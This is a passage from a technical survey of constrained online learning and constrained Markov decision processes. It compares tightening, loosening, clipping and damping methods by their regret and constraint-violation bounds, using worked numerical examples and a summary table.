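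With η = 1, the multiplier reaches 80 after about 3,960 rounds. The learner then plays the safe action for the remaining 6,040 rounds while the multiplier climbs to about 140. It finishes 60 under the limit, but earns a total reward of about 3,170 instead of 8,000.

With η = 1/√T, a longer horizon does not help. While the learner plays the good action, the tightening adds ηε = 2/T to the Lagrange multiplier each round, or 2 over the whole run, far short of the 80 needed for the learner to switch to the safe action. Even at 160,000 rounds, when half the margin is left, the learner never plays the safe action and ends about 200 over the limit. The tightening is too small because it assumes a total violation of 2√T. Total violation of the stricter limit can reach the final multiplier divided by η, which is 80√T when the multiplier is 80. Cancelling this much requires ε = 80/√T, which leaves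 at least half the margin only from 256 million rounds on.

A tightening that shrinks over time has a different problem, because the multiplier stays high long after the safe action meets the stricter limit again. Let ε be 2/√t in round t, with η = 1. The learner switches to the safe action around round 425. That action meets the stricter limit again from round 40,000 on, but by then the multiplier is about 400, and the learner keeps playing the safe action until the multiplier is back at 80, near round 144,000. By then it has earned about 340, when the good action would have earned 115,000.

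### What no algorithm can avoid

Some of this loss is a fault of the method, since a learner that knows all the costs should always play the good action. But if the learner has to estimate the costs, it cannot be sure that the good action's cost is 0.5 and not 0.501. To be safe in both cases, it has to play the safe action about 9 percent of the time, and it loses the same share of its reward.

Suppose the learner may lose at most 1 percent of its reward, or 0.008 per round. Since each unit of caution reduces reward by 80 units, the learner must estimate the cost of the good action to within 0.0001. If the cost in each round is either 0 or 1, that takes on the order of (0.5/0.0001)² = 25 million observations. If the learner may instead exceed the limit by 0.008, it only needs an accuracy of 0.008, which takes about 3,900 observations.

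Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that this gap is real. Their setting is that of CSPDA, the tightening algorithm of Bai and his coauthors: a constrained MDP with discount factor γ and a simulator. The learner has to find a policy whose reward is within α of the best. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is of order

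SA/((1 − γ)³α²) if the policy may violate the constraint by up to α,

SA/((1 − γ)⁵δ²α²) if the policy may not violate it at all.

The first number is the same as for a problem with no constraint, so a constraint that the learner may slightly violate makes the task no harder. The second has a matching lower bound, which holds for every algorithm when α is small and γ is close to 1. The proof of this bound uses SA + 1 decision processes that differ only in a single transition probability, and counts the samples needed to tell them apart. The paper calls the second case "strict feasibility", although the policy only has to meet the limit, without a margin.

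Ruling out violations multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/((1 − γ)δ)², where δ is the margin. Discounted totals can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)δ is the margin as a share of the largest possible total. If that share is 1 percent, the factor is 10,000.

The earlier bound for CSPDA does not beat this limit, although it contains only 1/(1 − γ)². Bai and his coauthors scale all totals to lie between 0 and 1, and Vaswani and colleagues calculate that the factor becomes 1/(1 − γ)⁶ on the common scale.

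The same algorithm achieves both rates, and the two cases differ mainly in where it sets the limit. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples, then solves the estimated problem with a primal-dual method. To rule out violations, it tightens the limit by an amount of order α(1 − γ)δ. If small violations are acceptable, it loosens the limit by 3α/8. Loosening gives every policy that meets the true limit a margin, so the Lagrange multiplier stays below a bound that depends on α and not on δ. In the three-action example, loosening the limit by any amount up to 0.4 fixes the multiplier at 0.5, while tightening fixes it at 80.

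The algorithm takes δ as an input, but Vaswani and colleagues show that it can first estimate δ to within a factor of 2, using on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³δ²) additional samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the margin is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead if the learner takes more samples. The factor 1/(δ²α²) also appears without discounting, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), where the algorithm tightens the limit by αδ/32.

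### The same gap without a simulator

Chang Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that the same pattern holds for a learner without a simulator. With H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/α² episodes if it may violate the constraint by α, and SAH⁵/(δ²α²) if no violation is allowed. The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies here, because a simulator can generate episodes, so learning from episodes alone cannot be easier.

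Ruling out violations therefore takes H²/δ² times as many episodes. In the five-day hospital example, a limit of 2 critical days gives a margin of 1, so the factor is 25. A limit of 1.1 critical days would give a margin of 0.1 and a factor of 2,500.

Over T episodes, tightening by ε reduces the paper's violation bound by εT and adds (ε/δ)HT to its regret bound. With ε of order √(SAH³/T), the violation disappears and regret is of order H^2.5·√(SAT)/δ. This regret is smaller than that of DOPE+ by a factor of √S, but DOPE+ keeps every episode within the limit. Both of the paper's bounds also contain terms with δ − ε in a denominator, which grow without limit as ε approaches the margin δ. These terms come from the primal-dual method that solves the estimated problem before each episode. More computation makes them smaller, but only while ε is less than δ.

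If the learner instead loosens the limit by the same amount, neither bound depends on δ. Regret and violation are then of order √(SAH³T), the best possible order for regret even without a constraint.

### When the learner sees constraint values through noise

Aggarwal derives a different kind of limit from a pair of problems. In both, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. The constraints are

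g(x) = ρ(x − 1) in problem A,

g(x) = ρx in problem B,

for some small ρ. In A the learner may play any x, and 1 is best. In B it may only play 0. The two constraints differ by the constant ρ, and the learner observes their values with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The average of T observations is off by about σ/√T, so if ρ is smaller than that, the learner cannot tell which problem it faces. A high x then overspends in B, and a low x gives up reward in A.

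Proposition 3.3 makes this exact. If a learner's expected violation is at most V on every problem of this kind, for some V between 0 and T/2, then on some problem its regret is at least

(T/4)·exp(−4V²/(σ²T)).

Solving for V shows that a learner with regret of at most R, where R is below T/4, has a worst-case violation of at least

(σ/2)·√(T·log(T/(4R))).

For regret of order √T, this lower bound on the violation is of order σ√(T log T). Over a million rounds with σ = 1, a regret of 1,000 forces a violation of at least 1,175 on some problem. Holding the violation to √T = 1,000 forces a regret of about 4,600. That is just under half a percent of T, and the percentage does not shrink as T grows if the violation is still held to √T. If the violation V is close to zero, the regret is at least about a quarter of T.

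Aggarwal names two assumptions under which other methods escape this bound:

- **Exact constraint values.** Without noise, one observation is enough to tell A from B.
- **A known strictly feasible action.** Problem B has none. Starting from such an action, Hutchinson and coauthors used pessimistic estimates of fixed linear constraints to achieve regret near √T with no violation, with high probability.

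The constraints in the proof are fixed and linear, and being given their slopes or the distribution of the noise does not help the learner. Being given the fact that x = 0 satisfies the constraint does not help either, because in B this action lies exactly on the limit and has no margin.

The proof also relies on problems whose margin is zero or close to it. The margin is zero in B and ρ = 2V/T in A. Letting the learner assume a fixed margin δ rules out this pair, even if the learner does not know which action has that margin. Kim and Lee's zero-violation result from 2023 therefore does not contradict the proof, because their learner assumes a margin, though it knows no safe action.

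Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, achieves √T regret and a violation of order √(T log T) without a margin. It keeps a running balance of the overspending it observes, resets the balance to zero when it turns negative, and gives the constraint a weight that grows exponentially with the balance. Because of its constants, LEDGER's violation bound is far above the lower bound. Over a million rounds, with the noise, the slopes and the size of the action set all equal to 1, LEDGER's bounds are about 4,400 for regret and 130,000 for violation. At that regret, the lower bound on violation is about 1,000.

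### Loosening in place of a margin

For constrained MDPs with random constraints, √T violation without a margin dates back to 2020, when OptCMDP, one of the algorithms in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, achieved it by solving a linear program before each episode. Algorithms that also cope with adversarial constraints did worse. The previous best, a primal-dual method by Stradi and coauthors, has regret and violation of order

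min{√T/ρ², T^(3/4)},

where ρ is the margin. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* reduces both to √T, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm called WC-OPS. For a million episodes and a margin of 0.4, the earlier rate is 6,250 and the new one 1,000, if we ignore constants. For any margin below about 0.18, the earlier rate is T^(3/4), or 31,623. With a margin of 0.01, √T/ρ² becomes the smaller of the two only after 10¹⁶ episodes.

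WC-OPS has no dual variable. It estimates the cost of each action in each state, subtracts a bonus for uncertainty, and considers only the policies that stay within the limit under these low estimates. It then moves gradually towards the better policies in this set. With high probability the set contains every policy that meets the true limit, so the best allowed policy is a candidate even if no policy meets the limit with a margin. The overshoot in an episode is at most of the order of the bonuses for the states and actions that occur in it. Each bonus shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the bonuses add up to order √T. Because each episode's overshoot is bounded separately, the bound also holds for positive-part violation.

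If the observed violation exceeds a threshold of order √t, WC-OPS stops treating the constraints as random and gives more weight to recent costs. Against an adversary, the violation bound is the same as before, and the margin affects only the reward guarantee, which is a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, minus a term of order √T.

In simulations with random constraints, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and a lower violation. A primal-dual algorithm from the same 2020 paper as OptCMDP, whose guarantee depends on the margin, had higher regret than both. The theoretical constants are again large, so for the five-day hospital, the violation bound drops below the worst case of 3 excess critical days per patient only after about 10 million patients.

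In online convex optimization, Yu and colleagues keep the dual variable but stabilize it differently. Their 2026 algorithm updates a balance Q and computes from it a weight w on the constraint:

Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + gₜ(xₜ) − Rₜ

wₜ = γₜ·exp(γₜQₜ), with γₜ of order 1/√t

Each round, the learner takes a gradient step on the loss plus wₜ times the constraint. The new element is the regularizer Rₜ, which the learner subtracts from the balance.

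In the earlier drift arguments, the only term that makes a long queue shrink is proportional to δ, so it vanishes without a margin. Yu and colleagues start from an inequality that has roughly this form, with a constant c:

Regret + exp(γQ) ≤ c√T + c·√(Σₜ wₜ²) − Σₜ wₜRₜ + Σₜ wₜgₜ(x*).

On average the last sum is at most zero, because the learner fixes wₜ before it sees the random constraint gₜ, and the benchmark x* satisfies the constraint in expectation. To offset the second term on the right, which comes from taking gradient steps with large weights, the learner chooses Rₜ so that wₜRₜ is at least as large as that term's growth in round t. Regret is then of order √T.

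The balance Q is also bounded, because regret cannot be lower than a constant times −T. This means exp(γQ) is at most of order T, so Q is at most of order log(T)/γ, or √T·log T. The violation equals the final balance plus the sum of all Rₜ, so a large regularizer would stabilize the balance but permit more violation. With the paper's choice, this sum is also at most of order √T·log T.

Tightening adds ε to the update of the dual variable, while Yu and colleagues subtract Rₜ, which gives the learner a looser limit. WC-OPS also loosens the limit, by using low estimates of the cost, as does the relaxed version of Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm.

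Sarkar and Sinha (2025) cover adversarial constraints in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*. After acting, their learner sees each constraint exactly, and the benchmark has to satisfy all of them. Under these conditions, Guo and coauthors showed in 2022 that positive-part violation of order T^(3/4) is possible without a margin, and Sinha and Vaze reduced this to √T·log T in 2024 for a learner that knows T. Sarkar and Sinha's algorithm does not need T. After every round t, its regret is of order √t, and its positive-part violation is of the same order up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm uses exponential weights. It needs no regularizer because the benchmark never violates a constraint and the running total of positive-part violation never falls. Because of the logarithmic factors, the violation bound is below the worst possible violation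 only after about 4 million rounds.

### For which margins and horizons tightening pays

Suppose a learner overspends by C√T. It can accept this, or it can tighten by C/√T. Some policy meets the stricter limit once T is at least (C/δ)². If the strictly feasible policy earns nothing, which is the worst case, tightening costs at most a share C/(δ√T) of the reward. With C = 2, the required number of rounds is:

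| Margin δ | Some policy qualifies | At most half the reward lost | At most 10% lost | At most 10% lost, if C is 2/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 15,625 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 1,600 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 4 million | 40 billion |
| 0.001 | 4 million | 16 million | 400 million | 4·10¹⁴ |

The last column covers primal-dual learners whose violation bound is of order √T/δ, such as the one by Bernasconi and colleagues. Their horizons grow as 1/δ⁴ instead of 1/δ². When the margin is small, it is therefore better to tighten a method whose violation bound does not depend on the margin. The violation bounds of OptCMDP, WC-OPS and the algorithm by Yu and colleagues do not get worse under a stricter limit, as long as some policy still meets it. When the constraints are random, the usual rule for ε therefore gives these methods zero violation at the end.

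Whether tightening is worthwhile depends on how much harm overspending causes. In the three-action example, it is worthwhile only if going one unit over the limit is worse than losing 80 units of reward. That may be true of a legal limit but is unlikely to be true of an advertising budget. In the earlier two-action example, where the margin was 0.4, preventing one unit of overspending loses one unit of reward.

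Tightening can lose little reward even when the margin is small. If the safe action in the three-action example earned 0.79 instead of nothing, the margin would still be 0.01 and the learner would still need 40,000 rounds before any policy qualified. But over 160,000 rounds, tightening would lose 800 units of reward instead of 64,000.

On shorter horizons, the learner can tighten by less than the rule requires and accept the remaining violation. With 10,000 rounds and the original three actions, a tightening of 0.005 would cancel 50 of the 200 units of overspending but halve the reward, so accepting all 200 is probably better. The same problem arises in bandits with knapsacks when the budget is scarce, because the margin is only B/T. If a constraint can never have a margin, as with an equality, the learner has to use a method that does not need one and accept a violation of about √T.

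## Zero in total versus zero in each round (from 2021)

In the two-action example, a primal-dual learner can end up alternating between the risky action, which costs 0.9 against a limit of 0.5, and the safe one, which costs 0.1. The values of g then run

+0.4, −0.4, +0.4, −0.4, …

and their sum returns to zero after every second round. Over 10,000 rounds the cumulative violation is zero, but the positive-part violation is 2,000.

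Tightening barely reduces the positive-part violation. With ε = 0.02, the learner plays the risky action in 47.5 percent of rounds, which lowers the cumulative violation to −200 but the positive-part violation only to 1,900. This learner could bring the positive-part violation to zero by tightening alone only if ε equaled the whole margin of 0.4, and it would then never play the risky action.

### When offsetting is acceptable

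Offsetting suits limits on money or energy. A company that overspends its advertising budget on Monday can spend less on Tuesday. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, write that guarantees on the total apply only where constraints are cumulative in this way.

Zero total violation does not suit limits that protect people from injury. An overdose of anaesthetic in one operation and an underdose in the next average out to the right dose, but both patients are harmed. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as an example, along with power grids, where every overload adds heat and mechanical stress.

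In constrained reinforcement learning, the positive-part measure uses each policy's expected cost. A learner that tosses a fair coin between the two actions in every round has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, so its positive-part violation is zero. The alternating learner has a violation of 2,000, although both play the risky action about equally often. If harm is proportional to cost, they do about the same total harm. The difference matters when harm rises steeply above the limit, or when each round affects a different person and nobody should face more risk than the limit allows.

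Oscillation is a problem even when the learner trains in a simulator, because the usual guarantee covers a mixture that picks one of the T training policies at random. If people deploy the last policy instead, it may break the limit.

The oscillation comes from the method itself and is not just an artifact of the proofs. Müller and colleagues ran the standard primal-dual algorithm on a random problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, designed so that the reward and the constraint conflict. The algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run. A larger step size made it oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings.

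### Clipping removes the margin

An obvious remedy is to replace g with max{0, g} throughout the algorithm. The virtual queue then adds up only the overshoots, so any bound on the queue also bounds the positive-part violation.

The clipped constraint max{0, g} is never negative. At the strictly feasible point x°, the original constraint is at most −δ, but the clipped one is zero. The drift argument requires the negative value to show that a long queue shrinks. After clipping, the queue cannot shrink, because no update adds a negative number to it. The learner also cannot tighten the clipped constraint, since no point satisfies max{0, g(x)} + ε ≤ 0.

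Yi and his coauthors encountered this problem when they clipped the constraint in Yu and Neely's algorithm for fixed, known constraints. They kept regret at order √T and proved a positive-part violation of order T^(1/4), the same rate that Yu and Neely had for cumulative violation without a margin. Yu and Neely's bound becomes constant when a margin exists, but Yi and his coauthors could not show this for the clipped version, which they attributed to the missing Slater point. In their simulation of 5,000 rounds, the positive-part violation was only slightly smaller with clipping than with the original algorithm.

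Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, make the same objection to Slater's condition itself, which excludes every constraint of the form max(0, g). They add that bounds with the margin in the denominator can be arbitrarily loose. Their method clips the constraints at zero and needs no margin. A version of the 2026 algorithm by Yu and colleagues does the same, and both methods have positive-part violation of order √T·log T.

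### Getting the margin back

Clipping can leave the margin intact if it affects only the Lagrange multiplier. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Network Cumulative Constraint Violation for Distributed Bandit Convex Optimization*, study a network of agents that exchange their current points with neighbours. After each round, each agent learns the values of its own loss and constraint at two points and uses them to estimate the gradients. An adversary may change the constraints, but some point x° must satisfy all of them with margin δ in every round.

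For a single learner, the price after round t is

qₜ₊₁ = γₜ·max{0, gₜ(xₜ)},

where γₜ grows over time. The price has no memory. It depends only on the latest overshoot and is zero after any round within the limit, so past underspending never earns the learner permission to overspend.

The learner then multiplies this price by the original constraint, not the clipped one. At x° the product satisfies

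qₜ₊₁·gₜ(x°) ≤ −δ·γₜ·max{0, gₜ(xₜ)}.

The right-hand side contains the overshoot in round t. If we divide by γₜ and sum over all rounds, the comparison with x° therefore bounds exactly the quantity we want:

δ·Σₜ max{0, gₜ(xₜ)} ≤ E.

Here E collects the learning errors. With the clipped constraint, the left-hand side would be zero and the inequality would be empty.

Without a margin, we can compare the learner only with a point that satisfies the constraints. This comparison bounds the sum of the squared overshoots by E, so over T rounds the overshoots themselves can add up to as much as √(TE). For convex losses, with the step size that gives regret of order √T, E is also of order √T. The margin therefore reduces the bound on the positive-part violation from T^(3/4) to √T, or from 1,000 to 100 over 10,000 rounds if we ignore constants and the factor 1/δ. For strongly convex losses, which curve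 upward at a known minimum rate, E is of order log T, and the bound falls from √(T·log T) to log T. All these bounds hold in expectation. The learner needs a bound on the constraints' slopes but doesn't need to know δ or x°.

Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier one that clips the constraint, in a simulated regression problem with 100 agents. Their algorithm had a much lower positive-part violation and almost the same loss. The test was easy for a method that relies on a margin, because every constraint holds by a wide margin at one corner of the allowed region.

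### Damping the oscillation

Müller and his coauthors changed the algorithm so that the policy and the price settle down. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

r(π) − λ·g(π) + τ·(entropy of π + ½λ²).

The entropy measures how random the policy is, so the first new term rewards the learner for mixing actions. λ is updated to make the whole expression smaller, so the second term keeps λ small. With both terms, the problem has a single solution, and the policy and λ approach it instead of circling around it.

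In the two-action example, the derivative with respect to λ is zero at the solution, which gives g = τλ. The regularized learner therefore exceeds the limit by a fixed amount in every round. With τ = 0.1, it plays the risky action with probability 0.62 and exceeds the limit by about 0.09. With τ = 0.01, the excess is about 0.01. A smaller τ reduces the excess but damps the oscillation more slowly.

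At the best trade-off between the two, Müller and colleagues bound both the positive-part violation and the positive part of the regret, which ignores episodes where the learner beats the benchmark, by order T^0.93. Over a million episodes, T^0.93 is about 380,000, or 0.38 per episode, and halving that average takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. This was still the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, since OptCMDP's √T bound relies on linear programs. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) later achieved √T without linear programs, though its guarantee does not cover the last policy.

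In the simulation, the regularized algorithm's oscillations died out. Müller and colleagues set its parameters by hand, because the theorem's values produce a benefit only after many episodes. The standard algorithm did better on cumulative violation, however.

A bound on the positive-part violation also limits how many episodes are unsafe, which a bound on the total cannot do. If the learner tightens the limit by ε and its positive-part violation of the stricter limit is at most V, every episode that breaks the true limit breaks the stricter one by more than ε, so there can be at most V/ε such episodes. With V = √T and ε = T^(−1/4), at most 3.2 percent of a million episodes are unsafe. With V = T^0.93 and the ε that Müller and colleagues suggest, the bound is 62 percent, and ε is 0.62, which may be more than the margin.

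### A tightening that covers every episode

In the earlier proofs, only the total tightening has to cover the total error. Suppose the error is 1 in a single episode and the learner tightens by 0.01 in each of 100 episodes. The sums cancel, but that one episode is still 0.99 over the limit. For zero positive-part violation, the tightening has to be at least as large as the error in each episode.

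FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo, Wang and He, uses this idea. It combines the damping τₜ of Müller and colleagues with a tightening εₜ, and both shrink over time. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, tightening by 0.1 removes the excess exactly, and the learner plays each action half the time.

For a constrained Markov decision process with H steps and margin δ, the violation in episode t is at most

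max{0, Aₜ + (4H/δ)·τₜ − εₜ}

once εₜ has fallen to δ/2. The term with τₜ is the excess caused by damping. Aₜ measures how far the current policy and price are from the damped solution, and includes the errors from estimating the model. With a step size of t^(−5/6) and τₜ = t^(−1/6), both terms shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. The tightening is therefore

εₜ = 3.6·√(H³C)·t^(−1/6)·log(4SAHt/p)^(1/4),

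where p is the failure probability and C depends on the size of the problem and the margin. If εₜ is larger than the two error terms from some episode on, every later episode has zero violation.

The step involving Aₜ most needs checking. The damped solution, which is fixed in Müller and colleagues' proof, moves in FlexDOME as τₜ and εₜ shrink, yet the stated bound on the distance to it has no term for this movement.

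The theorem gives a positive-part violation of order 1 up to logarithmic factors, so the bound contains no power of T but may contain powers of log T. Zuo and colleagues call this "near-constant". The constant is enormous because the proof assumes the worst possible violation until εₜ falls to δ/2. For the five-day hospital, with a margin of 1 and p = 0.01, the tightening starts at about 12,000 critical days per stay and reaches half the margin after about 5·10²⁷ patients. Halving the margin multiplies this number of patients by about 500.

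Regret is of order T^(5/6), because the tightening shrinks as t^(−1/6) and its sum grows at this rate. Over a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The learner has to know δ, which sets both the cap on the Lagrange multiplier and the size of the tightening, but it does not need a safe policy.

CV-OPS, the 2024 algorithm that first searches for a strictly feasible policy, already had constant positive-part violation and regret of order √T. FlexDOME adds a regret bound in which a good episode also cannot make up for a poor one. Its second theorem adds a guarantee for the last policy. With fixed settings chosen for an accuracy α, the policy after about 1/α⁴ episodes, up to a logarithm, satisfies the constraint and earns a reward within order α of the best. Müller and colleagues needed 1/α¹⁰ steps even with exact evaluation of every policy, and their last policy could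 still violate the constraint by α. The shrinking schedule of FlexDOME's first theorem, which allows for estimation errors, corresponds to a slower rate of 1/α⁶.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, over five runs. They multiplied the tightening by 10⁻⁵, which in the hospital example would start it at 0.12 critical days instead of 12,000. When the learner had to estimate the limit from noisy observations, FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero in each episode, while the violation of two other primal-dual algorithms kept growing. With a known limit, FlexDOME was again the safest but had slightly higher regret than the better of the other two. Without damping, the oscillations came back. The experiments therefore support combining damping with tightening, but they do not test the theorem, because they used a much smaller tightening than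 it does.

### Zero violation while the constraints change

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider even sublinear positive-part violation unsuitable where a single violation can cause serious damage. DOPE+, like OptPess-LP, rules out such violations but must start from a known safe policy.

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) gives an algorithm for one fixed constraint that achieves g(xₜ) ≤ 0 in every round with regret of order √T. The learner sees the constraint's value and slope only at the points it plays. After each gradient step on the loss, it takes a second step that lowers g. The Polyak rule sets this second step's length from the overshoot and the slope, so a single step reaches the limit exactly if the constraint is linear.

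A constraint that changes between rounds is harder, because a point that was safe in the last round may no longer be. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, guarantee zero violation in every round under these assumptions:

- The constraint changes by at most v per round at any point. (They write δ for this, which here stands for the margin.)
- In every round some point satisfies the constraint with margin δ. It need not be the same point each time.
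- The learner knows a safe first point, and sees the whole loss and constraint functions after each round.
- The losses are strongly convex, the slopes of losses and constraints change gradually, and the losses change by at most V_f in total.

Their simplest algorithm plays the point xₜ that minimizes the previous round's loss subject to the previous round's constraint tightened by v. This point satisfies gₜ₋₁(xₜ) + v ≤ 0, so if the constraint function rises by at most v between rounds, then gₜ(xₜ) ≤ 0. The tightening covers the change in the constraint from one round to the next rather than an accumulated learning error, so it works in each round separately.

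This requires solving a constrained problem every round. The main algorithm does so only once, at the start, and afterwards adjusts a price. It first finds the point that minimizes the previous loss plus the priced constraint, and checks that point against the tightened limit. Then it updates the price and plays the minimizer at the new price. The update uses two learning rates:

- If the point is within the tightened limit, the price may fall, but not so far that the new point leaves it. The rate can be at most μ/L², where μ is the minimum curvature of the losses and L the steepest slope of the constraint.
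- If the point is over the tightened limit, the price has to rise far enough in a single step. The rate must be at least 2/μ_d, where μ_d is a lower bound on how strongly the constraint responds to the price.

The rate for raising the multiplier is never smaller than the rate for lowering it, and is usually much larger. Suppose the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is ½(x − 1)², and the constraint is x ≤ b. The limit b starts at 0.5, moves by at most 0.01 per round and never falls below 0.4. The learner then lowers the multiplier at a rate of 1 and raises it at a rate of 50.

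The algorithm starts at x = 0.49 with a multiplier of 0.51. If b drops to 0.49, the point is still allowed but is 0.01 over the tightened limit of 0.48. Raising the multiplier by 0.01 would be enough, but the algorithm raises it by 0.5, so the learner plays x = 0 in the next round and has a loss of 0.5. If b drops to 0.48 in that round, the best allowed loss is about 0.14. The multiplier then falls and the learner moves to x = 0.46. With linear constraints, the higher rate grows as 1/δ² and would be 800 for a margin of 0.1.

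Hamoud and colleagues compare the learner with the best allowed point of each round, a stricter benchmark than a single fixed point. Regret is of order

√((V_f + V_g)·T), with V_g = v·T.

The bound has a square root because the minimizer of a strongly convex loss can shift by about √a when the loss changes by a small amount a. If the changes over T rounds add up to V, the shifts add up to at most order √(VT). With fixed losses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is of order 100 for v = 0.0001 and of order 1,000 for v = 0.01. If v does not shrink as T grows, regret can grow in proportion to T. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the main algorithm's rate worsens to (V_f + V_g)^(1/7)·T^(6/7).

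### What each guarantee requires

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It also includes *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025), which allows higher regret to get positive-part violation below √T. The regret bounds are not all comparable, because FlexDOME's bound excludes offsetting and the last uses a benchmark that changes every round.

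| Guarantee | Method | What the learner must know or assume | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero cumulative violation after a start-up period, in expectation | Pessimistic-optimistic bandit algorithm | The margin δ, but no safe policy | √T/δ |
| Positive-part violation of order √T, no margin needed | Sinha and Vaze (2024) | One point satisfies every round's constraint | √T |
| Positive-part violation below √T | Sinha and Vaze (2025) | Bounded convex losses and constraints | More than √T |
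| Positive-part violation of order √T/δ | Zhang and colleagues | One point has a margin in every round; a bound on the slopes | √T |
| Constant positive-part violation | CV-OPS | A margin exists, but the learner need not know it | √T |
| Near-constant positive-part violation and a safe last policy | Zuo and colleagues | The margin δ, but no safe policy | T^(5/6) |
| Expected cost within the limit in every episode | OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | A safe policy and its expected cost | √T/δ |
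| Zero violation in every round, fixed constraint | Hutchinson and Alizadeh | Exact value and slope of the constraint at each point played | √T |
| Zero violation in every round, changing constraint | Hamoud and colleagues | A safe first point, the maximum change v, a margin in every round, and bounds on slopes and curvature | √((V_f + V_g)·T) |
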